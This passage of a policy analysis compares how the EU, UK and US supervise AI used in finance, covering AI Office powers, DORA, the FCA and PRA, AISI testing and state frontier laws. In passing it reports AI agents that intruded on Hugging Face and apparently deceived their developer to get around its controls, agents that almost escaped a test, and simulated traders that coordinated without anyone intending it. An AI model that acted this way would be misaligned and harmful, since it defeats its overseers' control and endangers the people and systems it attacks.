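The Omnibus also gave the AI Office exclusive responsibility for supervising an AI system when the same company, or companies in the same group, made both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on. Lawmakers wanted more coherent supervision, since the Commission was already solely responsible for the models. These powers began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

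The AI Office's exclusive responsibility has exceptions for fields with their own supervisors. The financial exception covers systems "provided by" financial institutions, so far as those systems fall under Article 74(6). A bank that trained its own general-purpose model and built a credit scorer on it would stay with its national supervisor. But an AI developer that built a scorer on its own model and sold it to banks seems to fall outside the exception, because the developer is not a financial institution. The AI Office would then supervise the developer. Its exclusive responsibility does not extend to outside customers, so the bank would still answer to its national supervisor.

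On this reading, the authorities listed below would supervise a credit scorer, unless a country has chosen a body other than its financial supervisor. The AI Office supervises the developer of the underlying general-purpose model in every case.

| Who builds the credit scorer | Supervises the builder | Supervises the bank's use |
|---|---|---|
| The bank, using another company's model | National financial supervisor | National financial supervisor |
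| A software company, using another company's model | National financial supervisor | National financial supervisor |
| The model's developer | AI Office | National financial supervisor |

When the developer builds the scorer, the two authorities will need each other's evidence, and the Omnibus only partly meets that need. A national authority that suspects the developer of a breach can ask the AI Office to act, but the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. The developer reports serious incidents to the Office, which must pass the information to the authority in the country where the developer or its legal representative is based. If the representative is in Ireland and the scorer fails at a bank in Germany, this provision does not require the Office to tell the German supervisor.

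The AI Office also may not use information it collects through its new investigative powers for purposes outside the AI Act. If it found that a popular scoring system gives erratic results, a banking supervisor might be unable to rely on that evidence to raise a bank's capital requirement. The restriction protects companies from having information they provide for one purpose used for another, but it makes it harder for the two kinds of supervisor to cooperate.

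### Conflicting guidance on one credit model

The euro area's largest banks have an additional supervisor, the European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises their soundness. Article 74(6) leaves enforcement of the AI Act to national authorities. In an opinion of 13 March 2026 on the draft Omnibus, the ECB stressed that finding and punishing breaches of the AI Act is not part of its job, and explained how this division could lead to conflicting instructions (European Central Bank, 2026).

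Many large banks calculate their capital requirements with *internal models*, which estimate risks such as how likely borrowers are to default. The AI Act does not treat these models as high-risk. But EU capital rules require a bank's internal model to play an essential role in approving loans, so that the bank can't show its supervisor one set of estimates and run its business on another. This ties the internal model closely to the credit scorer, which the Act does treat as high-risk. A prudential supervisor examines the internal model and a market surveillance authority examines the scorer, probably at different times. The ECB warned that guidance from the two authorities might conflict.

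The opinion does not give an example, but suppose 1,000 people apply for loans. Half live in districts where 2% of borrowers default, and half in districts where 6% do. A bank lends to anyone whose predicted default rate is below 5%. If its model takes account of the district, the bank lends to 500 people and expects 10 defaults.

The market surveillance authority then finds that the district is a proxy for ethnic origin and tells the bank to remove it. Everyone's predicted default rate becomes 4%, so the bank lends to all 1,000 and expects 40 defaults. The prudential supervisor may object that the default rate has doubled and that the model no longer separates safer borrowers from riskier ones. The bank could keep the district in its internal model and drop it from the scorer, but that would weaken the link between the two that the capital rules require.

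The ECB asked lawmakers for an explicit legal basis for sharing supervisory information with market surveillance authorities. The Act already directs national authorities that supervise banks to report relevant findings to the ECB, but it does not provide for information to go the other way. The final Omnibus left Article 74 unchanged. It did require market surveillance authorities and the bodies that protect fundamental rights to assist each other, including by exchanging information, and lawmakers could have used similar wording for the ECB.

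Sharing information would solve only part of the problem because, as the ECB acknowledged, the conflict lies in the requirements themselves. If the supervisors were merged, a single body applying both laws would still have to decide whether the bank may use the district, but it could at least give the bank one answer. National authorities that supervise the soundness of smaller banks may soon be in this position, as Article 74(6) can give them both jobs. These are still predictions, because the high-risk duties do not begin until December 2027.

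The ECB also asked lawmakers to exempt some simple statistical methods, such as logistic regression, which gives each fact about a borrower a fixed weight and turns the total into a probability of default. The ECB argued that people can fully explain how such a formula works and that banking supervisors already check it. This is a good argument about transparency but a less convincing one about fairness, because a formula with a visible weight for a person's district can disadvantage the same people as an opaque model. The Omnibus did not add the exemption to Annex III.

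### Overseeing suppliers through DORA

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, gives financial authorities direct oversight of some technology suppliers. The three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets can designate a supplier as critical. They consider how badly its failure would disrupt financial services, how many important institutions depend on it and how hard it would be to replace. One of the three then becomes the supplier's lead overseer and can demand information, carry out inspections and make recommendations.

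The authorities published their first list in November 2025 and are supposed to update it every year. It named 19 suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no specialist AI developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral. These three cloud companies also develop AI models, but they are on the list mainly because so many financial firms rely on their computing services. Banks can rent other developers' models through these clouds, so an overseer may examine how the cloud company delivers a model without being able to ask the developer how it trained the model or when it will replace it.

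The authorities could add an AI developer to the list if enough financial firms came to depend on that developer. They identify critical suppliers using registers in which financial firms record their technology contracts. The registers might help them measure a common exposure, but they are organised by supplier and service, so they would not necessarily show which version of a model each firm uses.

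The overseers have weaker powers than the AI Office. Suppose a supplier has a worldwide turnover of €36.5 billion a year, or €100 million a day. If it refuses to provide information, the lead overseer can charge it up to 1% of its daily turnover, or €1 million a day, for at most six months, which comes to roughly €180 million. If it rejects a recommendation, it has to explain why but pays no fine. If the same company broke the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the Commission could fine it almost €1.1 billion.

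As a last resort, national supervisors can order banks to suspend or end their use of the supplier. But this would also hurt the banks, and a supplier that many of them cannot replace may doubt that supervisors would ever do it.

DORA is also designed to keep technology secure and running, so it is better suited to an outage or cyberattack at an AI developer than to a model that runs without interruption but misjudges loans.

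### Whether the Act regulates the right things

Gardhouse and colleagues criticise the AI Act as "artifact-centric", meaning that it regulates models and systems as separate objects. Many of an agent's risks come instead from the tools it can use, its permissions and the setting it works in. In their view, the Act rests on the assumptions that authorities can tell where a system begins and ends when a company puts it into use, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that each company in the supply chain has a clear role. These assumptions fit agents poorly because they can adapt their plans and combine several companies' tools.

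To test this criticism, suppose the bank first lets the trading agent write market summaries, then lets it place orders worth €1 million a day, and later raises the limit to €100 million. The higher limit could increase the potential loss a hundredfold, but the agent's status under the AI Act never changes, because trading is not a high-risk use at any amount. By contrast, a system that scores applicants for €500 consumer loans is high-risk from the start.

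Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that agents need closer monitoring than the Act's intermittent checks provide, and that dividing enforcement between the AI Office and national authorities could delay action. The Office has up to four months to answer requests, which supports their concern about delay, although this limit does not prevent faster action in an emergency.

The best reply is that the Act already takes account of an agent's setting, and that other EU laws deal with much of the rest. Nannini and colleagues point out that the law treats an agent built on another company's model as two regulated objects, the model and the system. The duties that apply to the system depend on its field, its actions and whose rights they affect. Different duties can therefore apply to two agents with almost identical software if one ranks invoices for payment and the other ranks people for loans.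 Nannini and colleagues advise providers to begin by listing all of an agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems, and the people it affects. That list covers much of what Gardhouse and colleagues think an artefact-based law misses.

Nannini and colleagues conclude that an agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. If they are right, a bank that introduces such an agent after December 2027 could not lawfully use it to score loan applicants.

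For the trading agent, MiFID II supplies much of what the AI Act lacks. Its order limits and kill function apply to what the agent can do in the market, and the supervisor can ask the bank to justify raising the daily limit from €1 million to €100 million. The criticism is therefore stronger against the AI Act alone than against EU law as a whole.

But the reply works only if another law fills the gap. The manufacturer's purchasing agent is normally neither high-risk nor under financial supervision, however large the contracts it can sign. Annex III does not list hacking tools either, so a security company that builds them around a rented model has no high-risk duties for the capability it adds.

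## The United Kingdom: strong financial regulators and no frontier AI law

British regulators closely supervise banks, insurers and trading firms, and apply their existing rules to any AI those firms use. But no British law places duties on a developer because of what its model can do. Britain therefore gives some idea of what financial rules can achieve without rules on model capabilities.

### Who can bind whom

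Britain split up its single financial regulator in 2013. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), now part of the Bank of England, became responsible for the soundness of banks, insurers and the largest investment firms. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) took responsibility for how firms treat customers and behave in markets, and for the soundness of smaller firms.

| Body | Its work on AI | Whom it can bind |
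|---|---|---|
| PRA | Soundness of banks, insurers and large investment firms that use AI | Those firms |
| Financial Policy Committee (part of the Bank) | Risks to the whole system, such as many agents selling at once | The PRA and FCA, within limits set by law |
| FCA | Treatment of customers and conduct in markets | Authorised firms, and anyone who offers a regulated service without authorisation |
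| AI Security Institute (AISI) | Tests of frontier models for dangerous abilities | Nobody |

The PRA and FCA have no separate rulebook for AI. In December 2025 the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, ruled one out because the technology changes "every three to six months", Hogan Lovells reports. The Bank and the PRA took a similar position in a letter to ministers in April 2026 but promised to keep it under review, according to *The Bank of England and PRA set out plans*, a summary by the law firm TLT.

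Two general duties cover much of what financial firms do with AI agents. The Consumer Duty requires firms to avoid causing customers foreseeable harm, and the Senior Managers Regime makes named executives personally accountable for parts of the business. If a lender's agent wrongly turns away thousands of applicants, the FCA can ask the responsible executive what she did to prevent it, and she cannot excuse herself by saying that a supplier built the agent.

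AISI has no comparable power over developers. It measured how well Claude Mythos Preview could hack, but it could not have delayed the model's release or restricted who could use it. It also depends on developers for access. In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. By October AISI had lost that access and regained it. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* attributes the interruption to the Trump administration, which had stopped testing bodies outside the US from examining such models.

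The interruption shows that voluntary testing can fail even when developers are willing to cooperate. A British law might not have prevented it, because an American company would still have had to obey its own government. But a law could have let Britain keep a model off its market until AISI had tested it, which would have given both the company and the US government a reason to restore access.

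### The frontier bill that has not appeared

Keir Starmer's government promised comprehensive AI legislation but did not deliver it. By mid-September 2026 his successor, Andy Burnham, had not introduced a bill either, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

The closest thing to a frontier AI law is the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the non-profit ControlAI drafted and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September. It is a private member's bill, meaning that an individual member of parliament proposed it rather than the government. As Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) explains, the bill would ban any AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get around human authorities. It would also have the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources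 that might contribute to such a system.

This is a capability rule with a very high threshold. AISI found that Mythos Preview could take over small, weakly defended networks. That is far short of neutralising a country's authorities, so the bill might at most treat such a model as a precursor. The bill would not affect a bank whose ordinary trading agent loses money. The bill was due for a second reading on 13 November, but private members' bills rarely become law and the government had not backed this one.

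The government has preferred to amend a bill already before Parliament. On 12 October Narayan announced changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would cover how serious AI incidents and near misses are identified, reported and reviewed. He also told developers not to release systems whose risks they cannot adequately control, but he had no legal power to stop them. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and public policy, objected that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no duty on developers. She added, in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, that incident reporting might apply only to the victims of an attack, such as operators of essential services.

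Reports from victims would still be useful, since Hugging Face noticed July's intrusion before OpenAI did. But a victim cannot explain why the agents attacked. If similar agents broke into a British hospital under the arrangement Polo describes, the hospital would have to report the attack but the developer would not.

Britain has reasonable grounds for not rushing into a frontier AI law. Most frontier developers are foreign, and a British ban on releasing a model would not stop an attacker abroad from renting it. Freely downloadable models may be only four to eight months behind the best closed ones, according to a speech by Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability. A British release restriction might therefore give British banks very little extra time to prepare. This argument is weaker against duties to test and report, because the results would help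 defenders even if the model were on sale everywhere else.

### What the May 2026 statement asked of banks

With no law directed at developers, the authorities turned to the likely victims. On 15 May 2026, about five weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the FCA, the Bank and the Treasury issued a joint statement on frontier models and cyber resilience. They judged that current models could already exceed a skilled human's hacking ability, at greater speed and lower cost. They told financial firms to take the following steps, as the text on the FCA's website sets out:

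- Boards should understand the risk well enough to direct spending, including on old systems that vendors no longer support, and firms should consider insurance.
- Firms should find, rank and fix software flaws faster, more often and in larger numbers, using automation where appropriate.
- Firms should keep track of outside software, including open-source code, and be ready to fix flaws that others discover in it.
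- Firms should limit access to their systems and consider defences that use AI.
- Firms should be able to recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

The number of flaws may be a harder problem than the speed of each repair. Suppose a bank's staff can fix 50 flaws a week and normally learn of 40. If AI tools raise the number they learn of to 120, the backlog grows by 70 a week and reaches 840 after 12 weeks. Until the bank hires people or automates the work, its safety depends heavily on which 50 flaws staff choose to fix each week. Automation also carries risks. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted organisations around the world, with no attacker involved.

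Narayan said a central monitoring service had helped the government cut the time taken to fix known weaknesses in its own systems from 50 days to eight. At that speed, the slow-patching bank in the earlier example would be exposed for six days instead of 28, though an attacker may need only one day.

The three authorities said they did not intend their statement to create new expectations. Any legal force it has comes from existing operational resilience rules, which require firms to identify their most important services, set the longest disruption each can tolerate and be able to stay within that limit. A bank that ignored the statement might find it harder to show that it was complying with those rules.

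The statement includes no actions for Anthropic or OpenAI. The financial regulators get most of their powers from the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, which does not require authorisation to train a language model. The Treasury could propose a law, but it cannot impose duties on a developer by publishing a statement.

The advice on third parties does not close this gap, because a bank has no contract with the developer of a model that a criminal uses against it. Banks pay for defences against a risk that depends partly on developers' decisions. Much of this spending would make sense under any regime, but a regulator that could also delay a model's release might give banks time to work through the backlog first.

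### Breeden's doubts about existing rules

Breeden (2026) discussed both attackers and AI agents in *Agents of change*, a speech at a European Central Bank forum in Portugal on 30 June 2026. She said that Britain's financial frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that a human probably could not approve everything an agent does.

The problem is clearest in payments. British law generally requires banks to refund payments that their customers did not authorise. Suppose a customer tells an agent to keep the fridge full for under £100 a week, and the agent sends £90 to a fraudulent shop. The customer authorised the agent and the budget but never saw the payment. Breeden asked how people should give consent that covers many transactions, and who should be liable when one is mistaken or fraudulent. The Treasury plans to consult on how payment regulation should adapt.

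In trading, she thought supervisors would have to know not only whether each firm uses its models well, but also whether anyone can observe and contain what all the agents do together. The Bank is working with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements' innovation arm on simulations to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding.

Breeden raised several measures, all of them as questions:

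**Enhanced recovery.** Deposit insurance lets customers get their money if a bank fails financially, but a solvent bank whose core system attackers have corrupted may be unable to tell how much money each customer has. Breeden asked whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic functions, and cited Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme of 2022. The second bank would presumably need recent account records and a way to identify the first bank's customers. It would also need to run different software, or the same attack might disable both. Breeden also suggested that key firms might need a completely separate backup system or the ability to rebuild a compromised system from scratch.

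**Guardrails in markets.** She asked whether markets need something like circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models cause a collapse. Britain largely kept the EU's algorithmic-trading rules when it left, so each trading firm must already be able to cancel its own orders immediately. A market-wide switch would add a way to act when many firms each see nothing wrong with their own agents. She did not specify whether it would shut down the agents or only halt their trades. The government has rejected a different proposal, an emergency switch for AI models themselves.

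**Public policy goals for agents.** Breeden also wondered whether firms could build public policy objectives into their agents' goals. A trading agent might, for example, accept a slightly worse price to avoid selling into a panic. A firm that did this alone would lose money to its rivals, so the idea probably needs a rule that binds all firms.

Breeden said in the speech that more sophisticated frameworks "may be needed", which is more cautious than CNA's report that the Bank had signalled a need for bespoke AI regulation, in a potential change of approach. She had also signed the April letter that kept the existing approach under review. In November Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Financial Policy Committee, gave a speech on agents and financial stability without calling for new regulations. He compared the use of agents to other cases in which someone delegates a task and the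 delegate pursues the wrong goal.

In late 2025 the Bank of England held three roundtables with banks and insurers. Most participants also saw no need yet for rules specific to AI, though firms have an interest in avoiding new rules. The Bank's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records that several participants agreed with part of Breeden's diagnosis. They doubted that having a human in the loop would keep working as agents spread, and they found it less and less practical to validate a model by understanding its inner workings. They suggested relying more on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes.

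### How much autonomy firms have granted

Breeden said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. The Bank and the FCA published better evidence on 26 October 2026 in their fourth survey of AI in financial services, which Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) summarises. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI. The questions about agents went to the 105 firms that completed the full survey, and 80% of those had deployed agents. Most of the agents supported decisions that people made and carried out, and only 2% of the firms reported agents with broad autonomy.

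These figures come close to showing how many firms let agents act with little supervision, which the Cambridge survey left open. Two per cent of 105 is about two firms. Even for planned uses, fewer than 10% of respondents expected agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026).

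However, the results describe only the firms that took part, not the whole sector. About 84 firms reported agents, so if none of the 91 firms outside the full survey had any, the share among all 196 would be 43%. The mix of firms and the scope of the questions also changed after the 2024 survey, so the rise in AI use from 75% to 86% is hard to interpret. Even if the 105 firms in the full survey were a random sample, two positive answers would be compatible with a true share between about 0.2% and 7%.

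As in the Cambridge survey, the figures count each firm equally, whatever its size. The ten respondents with the most AI accounted for 43% of all reported AI systems and 62% of those that firms rated highly important. Firms were also describing their controls to their own regulators, which may have encouraged them to understate how much freedom their agents have.

The results on suppliers partly show how much firms depend on the same ones. Outside suppliers provided 39% of reported AI systems, but 53% of the highly important ones. The three largest suppliers of models over the internet accounted for 54% of reported relationships with such suppliers, so the largest must have at least 18%. This measure counts a minor trial the same as a system essential to a bank, so the share of important activity that depends on one supplier could be much higher or lower. For highly important systems from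 outside suppliers, 81% of firms relied on the supplier's assurances and the contract.

### Critical third parties

Britain can supervise a supplier directly. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if a failure or disruption of its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury first consults the financial regulators and gives the supplier a chance to object. In the EU, the financial authorities designate suppliers themselves.

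Once a supplier is designated, the Bank, the PRA and the FCA jointly oversee it under rules that took effect on 1 January 2025. The supplier must map what its critical services depend on, manage risks from its own suppliers, test whether it could cope with severe disruption, and report serious incidents to the regulators and its financial customers. The regulators can investigate the supplier and give it directions. If it breaks the rules, they can criticise it publicly or restrict its services to financial firms.

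By January 2026, a year after the rules took effect, the Treasury had not designated any companies. The House of Commons Treasury Committee urged it to designate the AI and cloud providers that the financial sector could not easily do without. It is unclear whether any AI developer has entered the regime since then.

Designation would make a developer answerable to financial regulators for the first time, but mainly for keeping its services running. If a designated developer released a new model that can break into company networks, it would make attacks on banks easier, but it might still meet every resilience duty as long as those banks could use its services without interruption. The regime also covers only the services a supplier provides to financial firms, so it would not reach a research experiment like the one that led to the Hugging Face intrusion.

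A designated supplier must also manage changes to its services, and this duty comes closest to addressing the problem of a shared model. Regulators could argue that it requires a developer to warn banks about a new version and release it in stages. But the regime, like DORA, is mainly about disruption, so a developer might well dispute that reading if its model never stopped working.

### Assistants outside the perimeter

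The critical third party regime deals with AI that reaches customers through a bank. Many people now ask a general-purpose assistant about their money instead of going through a bank. On 6 July 2026, Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director, published a review of AI in retail finance commissioned by the FCA's board. In the review's survey of over 5,000 consumers, 20% said they would probably use AI that acts on its own within goals they had set, a share the FCA equates to 11 million adults.

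Mills found the existing regulatory perimeter broadly sound because it depends on what a company does, not on the technology it uses. He thought most of the pressure on it came from general-purpose AI, according to Skadden's *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026). His first recommendation was that the FCA examine, within three to six months, how people use AI assistants outside the perimeter for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt, as Deloitte's *The future of AI regulation in UK financial services* explains. This could lead to assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude coming under financial rules, but Mills did not yet call for a change in the law.

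The boundary is hardest to apply to advice. Someone who asks an assistant how the state taxes pensions wants general information, which is outside regulation. But if a user gives the assistant her salary, debts and savings and asks which of two funds to buy, the answer may be a personal recommendation, which a human adviser would need authorisation to give. The company cannot tell in advance which kind of question a user will ask, and a long conversation may move from general information to personal recommendations or back.

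A client who gets bad advice from an authorised adviser can complain to an ombudsman, who can order compensation, but the user of an unregulated AI assistant cannot. Figures the FCA published in October show that four in five less-experienced investors aged 18 to 40 had used AI to help them invest, but only 40% of consumers realised they would have no recourse after acting on its advice. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that the FCA asked AI providers for clear disclaimers. These might inform some of the other 60%, but they would not entitle anyone to compensation.

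On 13 October Rathi told the Treasury Committee that the FCA was not yet seeking new powers over AI. He wanted to make full use of its existing powers, including those under consumer and money-laundering law. He accepted that the perimeter for advice might eventually have to move, but said this was a question for society and Parliament. His evidence is consistent with Mills, because the earliest date for the study Mills had asked for was only a week before the hearing, and the FCA cannot redraw the perimeter by itself.

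On 24 November, the day Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in Britain, the FCA set out how the existing regulatory perimeter applies to AI agents. According to The Paypers, a payments news site, a company does not escape regulation by calling itself a technology provider. If its agent makes payments, promotes financial products, arranges credit or gives financial advice, the company may need authorisation, either now or later as the product changes. The FCA said it would act against companies that offer regulated services without authorisation.

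The FCA also told authorised firms to work out how they would recognise a customer's agent and check what the customer had allowed it to do. It asked them to consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs, and what they would owe if something went wrong. Each bank therefore has to answer Breeden's question about liability for itself, at least until the Treasury consults.

The perimeter already appears to influence large technology companies. In Britain, Meta's agent Muse can renew car insurance, chase refunds and shop online, but unlike the American version it cannot see a user's bank balances, investments or mortgage to give personal guidance. Meta told reporters that it wants to connect Muse to British banking services only after talking to regulators and getting any licences it needs, according to Cyprus Mail's *UK financial watchdog warns tech firms over AI agents offering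 financial services* (2026). Meta chose to hold these features back and may have had reasons besides the law. But the case is consistent with a perimeter limiting the services a company offers without limiting its model's abilities.

The FCA has also told authorised firms that their reports of major incidents must cover significant AI failures and near misses. A British bank may therefore have to tell its regulator if its agent almost sends £10 million to the wrong account, but Britain places no equivalent duty on a developer whose agents almost escape from a test.

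### A forum without powers of its own

A personal agent that shops, pays and reads its user's email concerns several regulators. Four of them cooperate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF): the FCA, the Competition and Markets Authority, the Information Commissioner's Office and the communications regulator Ofcom. The forum is voluntary and cannot make rules, impose fines or give companies orders. Each member enforces its own laws.

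In March 2026 the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) published *The Future of Agentic AI*, a paper on likely developments. The paper warned that agents may learn to coordinate even if neither the developer nor the deployer intended it, which is the behaviour Dou, Goldstein and Ji found in simulated traders. It also said that readers should not take it as the policy of any member.

The four regulators went further in a joint statement on 30 October. They said existing law applies to personal agents and that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation deploying it. They said businesses should consider how users authorise an agent's actions, whether commercial interests influence its recommendations, who is accountable, and how users can get redress. They also said they would use their powers if they reasonably suspected unlawful conduct that could harm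 consumers or businesses.

A later report from the forum suggests that consumers are cautious. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) notes that the report cites a survey in which 66% trusted AI to compare prices but only 11% trusted it to place an order. That caution may limit losses for now, but it could fade as people get used to agents. The regulators would then be relying on companies to approach them before launch.

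They have asked for that. William Malcolm, an executive director at the Information Commissioner's Office, wrote on the day of the Muse launch that the forum had sent ministers a letter on the subject. It urged companies to approach regulators early and show that they meet their legal obligations before a product goes on sale (Malcolm, 2026, *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*). The forum cannot require this itself.

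The forum's membership also reflects its origins in consumer and digital markets. It includes neither the PRA, which supervises the soundness of large banks, nor AISI, which tests frontier models. The Bank has said it will work with AISI and the forum, including on the risks that frontier agents pose to financial stability. Statute requires the PRA and FCA to coordinate with each other, but AISI's part in any such work and its access to the models both depend on agreement.

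## The United States: state laws for developers, federal rules for financial firms

Congress has not passed a general law on AI, so California, New York and Illinois regulate frontier developers, and federal agencies apply older rules to the banks and brokers that use the developers' models. Unlike Britain, the United States therefore has both capability rules and prudential rules, but nobody designed them to work together.

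### Three state laws for developers

California acted first. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and then convened experts to work out an alternative, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The alternative became SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026.

SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including any later fine-tuning. Developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and publish a report with each new frontier model. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury,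 they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

Large developers also send the Office summaries of the risks from models they use internally. According to a bill analysis from the California Legislature, lawmakers removed assessments of these risks from the public disclosure rules and made the summaries confidential. SB 53 therefore covers some of what happens before a model's release, but it probably would not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face intrusion. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and a cyberattack counts only if the harm is catastrophic in scale. OpenAI might have had to report that its agents deceived it to get around its controls, if the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

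SB 53 doesn't set a safety standard, but California's attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish or report what the law requires, makes false statements about the risks of its models, or breaks its own safety framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, that is 0.2% of revenue. The EU could fine the same company up to €15 million.

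The attorney general also has to find out about a violation before acting on it. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required outside audits from 2030, a date meant to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, but the enacted law does not require them.

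New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments, it follows California's thresholds and most of its duties, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York also placed its AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises state-chartered banks and insurers. The department will therefore have responsibilities for both AI developers and financial firms, although the RAISE Act concerns only developers.

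Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Its main addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes this as a significant step beyond the other two laws. The audit partly addresses the objection about enforcement, since an auditor can examine a developer's records without waiting for a leak. But the auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law, which mostly means following its own framework, so a developer with a vague framework could pass.

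| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at imminent risk |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
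| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly, from 1 January 2028 |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties a year later |

The three laws are similar enough that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard, since a developer that sells across the country must comply with all three.

Congress could still override the state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot cancel a state law. The main bill in the House of Representatives is the FRONTIER Act, written by the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 1 December 2026 Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead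 without Obernolte. Her new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. If Congress set a seven-day deadline for incident reports, for example, it would replace California's 15-day deadline, but New York and Illinois could keep their 72-hour deadlines.

The state laws remain in place for now. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, so the bill's prospects depend largely on what the new majority does from January.

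### The exclusion of agents from bank guidance

Federal bank regulators have long worried about *model risk*, the danger that a bank loses money because it relied on a faulty or misused model. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued new guidance on it. The Federal Reserve calls the guidance SR 26-2. It replaced SR 11-7, which had shaped how American banks check their models since 2011. The OCC also withdrew its examiners' handbook on model risk and its 1997 guidance on credit scoring.

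The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. It advises a bank to keep a list of its models, have independent experts challenge them, normally test each one before first use, and compare each model's estimates with actual outcomes. The bank should also consider whether several models rely on the same data or assumptions and could fail at the same time. If it buys a model, it should understand the design and keep checking the results, even if the vendor withholds the code.

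This advice would suit AI agents fairly well, but a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance on the ground that such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a bank's formula for predicting defaults but not an agent authorized to send the bank's money.

Under the footnote, banks should let their existing risk management and governance practices guide the controls on anything the guidance omits. Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, similarly said at a meeting on 1 May that she expected other risk-management practices to support the adoption of agents. She also called for a review of whether the Federal Reserve's guidance on AI was "fit for the future".

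The exclusion has a limited effect on banks because SR 26-2 is not binding. The agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, and they expect it to be relevant mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They can still act if poor management of any model, including one the guidance excludes, leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice. The exclusion mainly removes a shared description of good practice that banks could have used to design their controls and examiners could have used to question them.

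Other laws still apply to what an agent does. A lender that rejects an applicant must give the actual, specific reasons for its decision. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a lender that used agents to verify new customers' identities. The agents settled about four in five cases on the same day, whereas staff had taken several days. But an internal audit found that the agents had been following an outdated policy and demanding checks that some customers no longer needed. The agents' actions were also logged in a way that nobody could match to individual cases. If one agent fetches documents, another interprets them and a third combines the results, the lender may be unable to work out the reasons it must give a rejected applicant.

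### What followed the exclusion

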